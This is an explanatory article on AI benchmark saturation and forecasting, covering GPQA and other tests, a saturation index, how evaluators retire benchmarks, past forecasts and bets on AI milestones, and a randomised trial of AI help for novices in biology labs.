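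Models can also reach human level on a benchmark before they saturate it. On GPQA, o1 beat OpenAI's experts in September 2024, and the best score then rose by about 18 points over the next year and a half. Anyone who dropped GPQA once models matched the experts would have missed that improvement.

To tell whether a benchmark is saturated or progress has stalled, we need to know the highest achievable score. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed when the best score was near 81%. If the flawed problems in OpenAI's audit were impossible, the highest achievable score was about 84%, so the benchmark was nearly saturated, rather than models having stalled with 19 points left to gain.

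### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the closeness of the top scores into a number between 0 and 1:

index = e<sup>−(gap / standard error)²</sup>

The gap is the difference between the best score, *p*₁, and the fifth best, *p*₅. Its standard error is

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₅(1 − *p*₅)) / *m*)

where *m* would normally be the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number instead, because the benchmarks they studied have anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. An index of at least 0.9 is "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 is "high", and 0.3 to 0.7 is "moderate".

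For GPQA Diamond, the top and fifth scores in Vals AI's table are 95.45% and 93.94%:

1. The gap is 1.51 points.
2. The square root of 198 is about 14, which gives a standard error of 8.4 points.
3. The gap is 0.18 standard errors, and the index is e<sup>−0.032</sup>, or 0.97.

With all 198 questions, the standard error falls to 2.25 points, the gap becomes 0.67 standard errors, and the index is 0.64. The same scores therefore count as either very highly or only moderately saturated, depending on the sample size chosen.

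Like GPQA, most of the benchmarks changed category when Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions. Only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is finished.

Neither sample size works well for every benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The published index is 0.92, but using all 500 problems would give 0.14, which wrongly counts as low saturation when the best model misses only four questions. The reduced sample size can overstate saturation. On GPQA, it gives 0.88 for an earlier top five led by Grok 4 with 87.7%, although the record later rose by nearly eight points.

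The index goes wrong in these cases because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 even though they describe it as stagnated.

It is safer to check separately whether the top models' scores are too close to distinguish and whether the best score is near the highest achievable. On GPQA, the top five models are within 1.5 points of each other, and a gap between two models would have to be about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. The highest score Artificial Analysis has measured is 96.3%, and the ceiling is about 97% if seven questions are faulty. GPQA meets both conditions, so it is saturated for the leading models.

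### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which came from 61 reports that AI developers published between 2022 and 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the properties at once. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. When benchmarks were compared by age alone, 42.9% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

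Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to resist saturation better than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, though models have now reached about 98% on its first version, in results that ARC Prize verified.

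The result for private tests is weak because only four of the 60 were private. Even if privacy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily miss a large benefit. Private questions still protect against leaks, but a benchmark can saturate without a leak if models improve.

The effect of size is partly built into the index. If the top five GPQA scores had come from a test with 10,000 questions, the index would have been 0.80 instead of 0.97. The same may be true of age, since older benchmarks tend to have longer leaderboards. Among five equally good models, luck alone separates the first from the fifth by an average of 2.3 standard errors of a single score, but among 20 the gap between first and fifth is only 1.1. A longer leaderboard can therefore make a benchmark look more saturated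 even if the models are no more alike.

This study is observational, so it can show which properties are associated with saturation, but not what would happen if a designer changed one of them. It did find that nearly half of a broad collection of well-known benchmarks no longer separated the best models well, so anyone choosing a fixed test should expect to replace it.

### How long four benchmarks lasted

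The table compares an early score with a later one. GPQA's early score is the best in its original paper, as Akhtar and colleagues record it. Epoch AI's own test of GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA gave 43%. The changes in the last column matter because scores on different sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between | Change of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
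| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (November 2023) | 91.7% (November 2025) | 24 months | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 80.2% on HLE-Diamond (by November 2026) | 22 months | A refined set of 1,000 questions succeeded the original 2,500 in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43 |
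| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months | None |

These benchmarks did not last long, even though their starting scores were very low. Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% to nearly 98% in less time than GPQA scores took to rise from 38.8% to 90%. Changes to the problems can't explain most of that rise. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of problems across FrontierMath. If the same share of Tier 4's problems had errors, and the best model at launch had solved all of them but been marked wrong, its true score would still have been below 50%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026.

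Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, mostly with short answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Humanity's Last Exam* as showing a large gap between AI and human experts. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. Some of that gap arose because the organisers considered only questions that leading models had failed. Scores on a test built this way start near zero however capable the models are, and a new model with different weaknesses can gain quickly.

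The jump from 8% to 80.2% also mixes two sets of questions. On the original set, according to Neuroscience News, models as advanced as Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to exceed 50%. A 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of that set's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, which probably limited the scores models could reach in those subjects. Part of the later rise may therefore come from better questions, and measuring how much would require running the same models on both sets.

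### Mastered the skill, or outgrown the test?

When the top models score high on a benchmark, they may have mastered what it tests, or the benchmark may be too easy, too small or too full of errors to show the remaining differences between them. Akhtar and colleagues regard the first kind of saturation as good news and the second as a reason to revise the test.

A good first step is to read the questions that the best models still get wrong. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven GPQA questions, and the specialists who checked the answer key for Recchia and colleagues disagreed with the key on seven. If these are mostly the same questions, the model has essentially mastered the set; if not, it may still have weaknesses that seven mistakes are too few to reveal. A model can master a test without a perfect score. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly misses one question on GSM8K, the school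 arithmetic test, but people also tend to get that question wrong.

A harder test in the same field can then show whether the models are alike. In Vals AI's table, Grok 4.6 scored 94.7% on GPQA, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.1 with 93.4%. On HLE-Diamond, the next version of Grok scored 23.2% and the next version of Claude scored 80.2%. Some of this gap may come from HLE-Diamond's humanities questions and images rather than its science questions, or from other changes between versions. But a gap of 57 points makes it unlikely that the earlier versions were equally good at academic questions.

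The leading models seem to have mastered four-option science questions of GPQA's difficulty, so reaching the milestone was a real achievement. They also still seem to differ in their wider knowledge and reasoning, but GPQA can no longer measure those differences.

### How evaluators retire a benchmark

Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models and keeps the old results as an archive. This saves money, but readers can't compare new models with the old ones on GPQA.

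Artificial Analysis removed GPQA from its general index but still lists it among its evaluations. Its index changed several times in 2026:

- In January, version 4.0 replaced MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench with newer tests. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50.
- In June, version 4.1 moved to harder editions of two tests of AI agents.
- On 4 September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called exceptional but saturated. The update also doubled the weight of private tests to 40%.
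- By late November, version 5.0.1 combined nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

The new tests get used up too. Version 4.0 introduced GDPval-AA, which uses OpenAI's office tasks. By November, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* listed an updated version of GDPval-AA as "Legacy", along with the original Humanity's Last Exam.

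When an index changes its tests, its scores before and after are on different scales, so the fall from 73 to 50 didn't mean models had become worse. A bet made in 2025 that a model would reach 75 on "the Artificial Analysis index" would have become much harder to win in January, unless it had named a version.

Evaluators have good reason to keep running a saturated test occasionally, because it may still separate weaker models when it can't separate the top ones. Vals AI, for example, measured 91.7% on GPQA for GPT-5.4, 83.1% for its Mini version and 77.5% for Nano.

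The test can also show how the price of a fixed level of ability changes. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 91.67%, but Luna costs a tenth as much per token. The saving on a whole run could be larger or smaller, because models use different numbers of tokens. A milestone such as "90% on GPQA for less than a dollar" can remain unmet long after a more expensive model has passed 90%.

### What replacement tests should give up

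In May 2026, Epoch AI suggested that new benchmarks would last longer if they gave up at least one of four convenient features of older reasoning benchmarks. The older benchmarks use only text, their tasks are short, their answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better on them than AI.

- Without the limit to text, a test can use pictures or physical layouts. Epoch AI photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the instructions where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.
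- Without the limit on length, a model might play a long series of strategy games and have to learn from its earlier ones, or write a compiler as fast and reliable as those in common use.
- Without easy grading, a test can include work that needs expert judges, such as a publishable article.
- Without human superiority, a test can use open mathematics problems or ask for the best possible solution to a practical one. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training.

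The last kind of test can remain useful after AI matches the human result. The best score on PostTrainBench was 51.1% in May, and Epoch AI saw no reason for progress to stop there. But as the gains get smaller, a faster program or a better-trained model matters less to most people, so the test may lose its practical meaning while higher scores are still possible.

Giving up one feature doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long. Epoch AI's own example is GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over very long inputs. Earlier models scored below 40% on it, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%.

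The advice about grading is also compatible with the finding that open-ended answers don't slow saturation. Many open-ended tests in that study have short answers that a program can check, as MATH-500 does, so the study tells us little about work that needs a human judge.

### Benchmarks with room left

These tests still had room at the top in the latest results from 2026:

| Benchmark | Work to be done | Best score | Caution |
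|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long jobs on a computer | 41.7% finished in full (Claude Fable 5.1) | Anthropic ran the test itself and changed some tasks and grading |
| GDP.pdf | Professional questions about 100 long documents | 33.2% (GPT-6 Astra, September) | Newer models may have done better |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) | The evaluators raised the budget for this model |
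| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 academic questions | 80.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | It may not last much longer |

GDP.pdf has 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages. Its scoring is usefully strict, because Artificial Analysis counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion the experts wrote for it.

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on tasks such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa form. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent is scored on both the share of tasks it finishes in full and the average share of checkpoints it passes.

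Steel.dev, a software company, collects these results from developers and researchers. Claude Fable 5.1's partial score is 77.9%, nearly twice its full-completion score, so it earned an average of about 62% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. The partial score will probably saturate first, but full completion is closer to what someone who delegates a job wants.

A benchmark can fail to separate the best models even when their scores are low. Meta reported 32.0% full completion for Muse Spark 1.3, almost ten points below Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.1. With only 108 tasks, the margin of error for that difference is about 13 points, so the two models might be equally good. Anthropic had also modified the test, so the two scores weren't measured under the same conditions.

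A bet on OSWorld 2.0 would need to name the release, because the benchmark's creators changed tasks and grading between June and August. It should also name an evaluator, because the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to a 3 September note in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*.

### A ladder of tests

If evaluators start looking for a successor only after a benchmark saturates, they may have no good measure of the top models until the successor is ready. They can avoid this gap by running several tests of different difficulty at once, so that models start improving on a harder test before the easier one saturates.

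The curve behind the ECI shows how far apart the tests can be. Suppose there are three tests with GPQA's rough slope of 0.155, whose difficulties are 136, 148 and 160. Leaving out lucky guesses, the formula predicts these scores:

| Model's ECI | Test A (136) | Test B (148) | Test C (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 142 | 72% | 28% | 6% |
| 148 | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| 154 | 94% | 72% | 28% |
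| 160 | 98% | 87% | 50% |

Every model in the table scores between 20% and 80% on at least one test, and the models with an ECI of 142 or 154 do so on two. These overlaps let an evaluator connect the tests. Without them, the evaluator couldn't tell whether 28% on B represented more or less ability than 72% on A.

If the best models gain 13 ECI points a year, they would need a new test about every 11 months, and each test would overlap with the next for about five and a half months. If progress speeds up, or a new model gains many points at once, the overlap shrinks. Harder tests should therefore be ready early, even if they are uninformative at first. A score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was of little use for telling which model was best, but it gave a baseline for measuring the rise over the next six months.

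The tests on a ladder should also measure similar things. GPQA followed by OSWorld 2.0 would be a poor ladder, because a model can be excellent at chemistry and bad at operating a computer. Even HLE-Diamond is an imperfect next step after GPQA, since it covers many more subjects. A better successor would have new, harder questions in the same three sciences, and evaluators would run at least a dozen models on both sets before they stopped using the old one.

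## Predicting when a milestone will be reached

People who choose a test and a threshold usually also want to know when a model will reach that threshold. The obvious method is to extend the trend in past scores, but for GPQA this gave a date ten months too early, for reasons that also apply to other benchmarks.

### Extending the curve

The best score on GPQA Diamond was 38.8% in November 2023 and 87.7% in December 2024. A straight line through these two points passes 100% in March 2025, so it is no use for long. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI avoids this problem. On that curve the score depends on capability, and if capability grows steadily, we can put time in its place. The logarithm of the odds then rises by the same amount each month:

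1. Remove lucky guesses by subtracting 0.25 from each score and dividing by 0.75. The two scores become 0.184 and 0.836, and the 90% threshold becomes 0.867.
2. Turn each result *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This gives −1.49 and 1.63 for the scores and 1.87 for the threshold.
3. Divide the rise between the two scores, 3.12, by the 13 months it took. The rate is 0.24 a month.
4. Divide the remaining gap, also 0.24, by that rate. The curve reaches 90% after one more month, in late January 2025.

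Both scores have to come from the same questions. People often give GPT-4's starting score as 39%, which a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* attributes to GPQA's extended set, which is larger than Diamond. Akhtar and colleagues record almost the same score for Diamond, 38.8%, so the mix-up makes no difference here. Starting from the 43% that Epoch AI measured for GPT-4 Turbo adds only a few days.

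In July 2025, the best known GPQA score was 88.4%, according to Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro achieved the first independently confirmed score above 90% in November. By then the fitted curve had reached 99%, which is probably higher than a model can score, because some of GPQA's questions are faulty.

### Why the date was wrong

The faulty questions explain very little of the error. If we fit a curve that levels off at 97% instead of 100%, the predicted date moves by about a week. Sampling error matters a bit more. A score of 87.7% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. If o3's true rate was 84%, the curve reaches 90% in March.

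The larger problem is that the December score came from an unreleased version of o3, and the version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 84.1%. A curve from GPT-4 to the released o3 reaches 90% in late July and predicts a best score of about 94% in November, close enough to Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% that sampling error could explain the difference. But a forecaster could not have drawn this better curve before April.

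Progress also seems to have slowed. In the 11 months after the December record, the log-odds rose about a sixth as fast as before. Much of the earlier rise came from o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and the first gains from a new method may be easier to achieve than later ones. Two points can't show a change of pace, because a curve with two free parameters always passes exactly through them.

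### What people forecast for GPQA

In March 2024, romeodean (2024) opened a Metaculus question, *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* The page shows a community forecast of 87.6% and a result of 87.7%. That forecast was recorded when the question closed, 11 days after OpenAI had announced o3's score, so the close match doesn't show foresight. When Manifold opened a similar market, the best score was 59.5%, from a majority vote over 32 answers by Claude 3 Opus.

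An early snapshot of Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores*, a question about GPQA Diamond, is more informative. It lists medians of 80.5%, 87.5%, 93.9% and 97.8% without naming the years, which are probably the ends of 2024 to 2027. If so, forecasters had not yet seen o3's result and underestimated the 2024 score by seven points. Their median for 2025 was about four points too low, and they put the probability of a score above 90% by then between 25% and 50%. Their 2025 forecast was still better than the fitted curve's, which was about seven points too high even though it used o3's score.

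### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Two researchers, Barnett and Besiroglu, thought this was much too high. They replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven events and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and three to one in their own favour for 1 January 2030. The table lists the events and Barnett's later view of each.

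| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone earns 25% |
| A training run that uses over 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or hardware worth $1 billion | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no real mathematical insight |
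| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on someone who may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably at near-human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had thought |

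Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2030 deadline. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet, but at those odds it was worth making if he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

Barnett chose mostly benchmarks because people who otherwise disagreed could accept them. Some people expect AI to have almost no economic effect until it suddenly improves itself beyond human control, but they would still expect high benchmark scores before then. A bet about the economy would not test their view. Barnett saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, so losing the bet would not commit him to expecting AGI soon.

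Several readers objected that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out. One suggested that the pessimist receive the money at the start and repay it with interest if the deadline passes safely. Without such an arrangement, a shortage of takers is weak evidence of what people believe.

On 30 June 2022, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the bet to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

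Both conceded the bet before two events had strictly happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but the bet required over 80% in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Conceding was probably still right, since AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 and the best models now score over 98% on a 500-problem selection from MATH.

After Minerva's result, Barnett downloaded MATH and read the problems for the first time. He had relied on other people's descriptions and chosen examples, which made the test sound like a collection of hard competition problems. Many needed only a standard formula, and a few were simple enough for the website Wolfram Alpha to solve. The 6.9% record was also less impressive than it looked, because nobody had seriously attempted the test and the record came from a version of GPT-2, which was an old and small model even then.

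Barnett concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, not that AI was better. A commenter replied that this was a reason to expect faster progress, because it meant existing models already had unmeasured abilities. Both points seem right. Reaching 90% on MATH meant less than Barnett had assumed, and his forecast should have started from the score that the best models of 2022 could reach, which was far above 6.9%.

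The structure of the bet also worked against him. If each of the seven events had an independent 20% chance, at least two would happen 42% of the time. Someone who judged each event unlikely on its own could easily overlook this.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Many others also underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped create MATH and MMLU, paid for forecasts on the prediction site Hypermind. For June 2022, forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the results were 50.3% and 67.5%. They had not expected MATH to reach 52% until 2025. They were closer on video recognition (forecast 73.0%, result 75.3%) and slightly too optimistic about image recognition under deliberate interference (forecast 70.4%, result 66.6%).

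Google published Minerva's result on the day the MATH forecasts closed. Had Google published it a day later, the record at closing would still have been near 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. One announcement like this can change how accurate a forecast for a single date appears, so that accuracy is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

A year later, as Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in*, the scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Metaculus did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt, who had made his own forecast this time.

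Steinhardt forecast progress on MATH by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how many points each might add. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, but the score rose by about 19. He had forgotten that the new, larger models would also train on more data. He had also overlooked that the new best model might be worse in some respects than the previous one. Listing causes this way takes more knowledge than fitting a curve, but it lets a forecaster see which assumption failed.

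The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, meaning people with excellent records of predicting other kinds of events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

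| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the program either. This supports using curves like the GPQA one, though many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, for which extending a trend is safest.

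The institute's later panel has continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the score has a margin of error of about 24 points. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

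In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). METR published a figure of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. Going from four hours to eight takes one doubling, and recent doublings have taken months.

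### Forecasts that were too fast

It would be easy to conclude that forecasters should just predict faster progress. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a useful corrective. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

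| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
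| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was good on benchmarks and worse on real-world measures. Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that seems theoretically possible, presumably because they hadn't looked up how the scoring works.

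Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of 88%, since it believed that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty and at least one model had solved 87% of them. OpenAI's later audit offers an explanation, because it suggests that the ceiling may have been only about 84%, below the median forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, even Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth out of 413 overall, predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, where he did worst relative to the others. AI Digest closed a second survey in January 2026 but can't score it until the year ends.

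The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate overall, but people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. A smaller group overshot by much more. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, and the middle half ranged from 52% to 78%. Epoch AI's figure of 40.7% is below that entire range. The 2026 audit suggests that the highest possible score on the original problems was about 67%, so the median forecast was close to a perfect score.

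Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) gave a median prediction of 64.6% for the top score on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2025. That was probably too high as well, since even the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only around 50%.

The forecasts of slow progress mostly started from a low score on a test that few strong models had attempted. The forecasts of fast progress tended to follow a sudden jump in scores, and they assumed that almost every question was sound. The GPQA curve also had the fault of relying on a sudden jump, because it was fitted to o3's.

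### A list that must be met in full

Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires one system to meet four conditions, and it has behaved differently from the benchmarks. Snapshots of the question show how the median predicted date has moved. The early snapshots are undated, but we can order them by the number of forecasters.

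| Snapshot | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, undated | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 |
| Metaculus, undated | 1,554 | 11 December 2026 |
| Metaculus, undated | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 |
| Metaculus, undated | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 October 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,800 | 23 August 2028 |

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* reports that the median date was once October 2025. In the nine months between the last two snapshots, the median date slipped by ten months, while the best GPQA score rose from under 90% to over 95%.

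Some delay in the median forecast is automatic, because forecasters have to drop dates that pass without the event. If they thought the event equally likely in every month, given that it hadn't happened yet, the median would move one month later each month and so stay the same distance away. The actual forecasts were close to this, with the median about two years away in both October 2025 and July 2026. Forecasters therefore seem to have learned almost nothing about this question from a period of rapid progress on benchmarks.

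That makes sense if a single condition is delaying the milestone. The chance of meeting all four conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one. Once a system is almost certain to do well on the SAT, higher scores can't bring the date forward. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single unified system. This is only one person's reasoning, but it fits that explanation. Developers also have little commercial reason to run some of these tests, so the question could stay open because nobody has tried.

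The rule for combining conditions can matter as much as the conditions. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their bet if any two of seven unlikely events happened. If a question instead requires four independent conditions and each has an 80% chance, the chance of meeting all four is only 41%. Real conditions are not independent, since general progress helps with most of them. The date still depends on the last condition to be met, so it helps to know which one that is likely to be.

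### Before giving a date

A few checks would have prevented many of the errors above:

- Read a random sample of the questions, not the ones in the announcement. If 80% of MATH's problems are routine, a random ten will include at least five routine ones more than 99% of the time.
- Find out which model set the current record, and how hard its developer tried. A low score from an old or small model says little about what the best current one could do.
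- Look for estimates of the ceiling, and leave room for them to be too high.
- Use past scores that would have counted under the resolution rule. For a bet on public models, leave out internal ones.
- Agree on what happens if developers deliberately slow down. One person who wanted to take the 2030 bet asked for it to be void in that case.
- Forecast a distribution instead of a single date.

A forecaster can get a rough distribution of dates by varying the uncertain inputs. In December 2024, the two main uncertainties in forecasting GPQA scores were whether o3's score was too high and whether progress would continue at the same rate. The table shows when the curve reaches 90% under different assumptions.

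| o3's true rate | Same pace as before | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7% | January 2025 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| 84% | March 2025 | May 2025 | November 2025 |

Only the slowest of the six cases gives the right month. A forecaster in December 2024 would still have had to decide how likely each case was, and after a year of very fast progress, few people would have given the slowest one much weight. But a forecaster who had seen it on the list would have been unwise to bet heavily on a date before the summer.

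## Reading a milestone once it has been reached

When a model reaches a threshold, people who bet on the date can settle up. Anyone who cares about the target question still has to decide how much the result should change their mind. This takes four steps:

1. Confirm the result, preferably with a score from someone other than the developer.
2. Find out how the developer obtained it, including the harness, the number of attempts and any human help.
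3. Compare it with what a well-informed person already expected.
4. Update the answer to the target question, but only for the part of the result that was news.

The first step was easy for the 90% milestone on GPQA, because independent evaluators confirmed Gemini 3 Pro's score. The third step makes the result much less exciting, because OpenAI had already announced 87.7% in December 2024, and a score just above 90% was hardly a surprise by November 2025. The December announcement was bigger news, since it put the record ten points higher than three months before.

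### A gold medal that carried little news

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament had thought this very unlikely. Yet Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about AI's mathematical ability.

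The contest couldn't show whether the new models were better than the old ones. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale on which 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they didn't solve was rated 50. A system whose limit lay anywhere between 25 and 50 would have got the same five right. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The lack of problems between 25 and 50 was bad luck, because the Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and since 2000 only one other contest had five problems rated 25 or below.

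Epoch AI also read the solutions and found no abilities that earlier models hadn't shown, but it was impressed by these models' reliability. Each had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. People can judge proofs written in this form, but a program can't check them, so the result is modest evidence about how well models would do other work of that kind, such as legal argument.

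People who had last thought about AI and mathematics in 2022 should still have changed their minds a great deal in July 2025, but those who had followed the scores until June had already made most of that change. Harder tests supplied the missing evidence within about a year, when GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The fourth step needs evidence about how well scores predict outcomes, and randomised trials provide the most direct kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. By then, leading models outperformed experts on several written biology tests, including one on virology. The models in the trial included o3, which scored well above human experts on GPQA.

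The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

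The main measure was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed one because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

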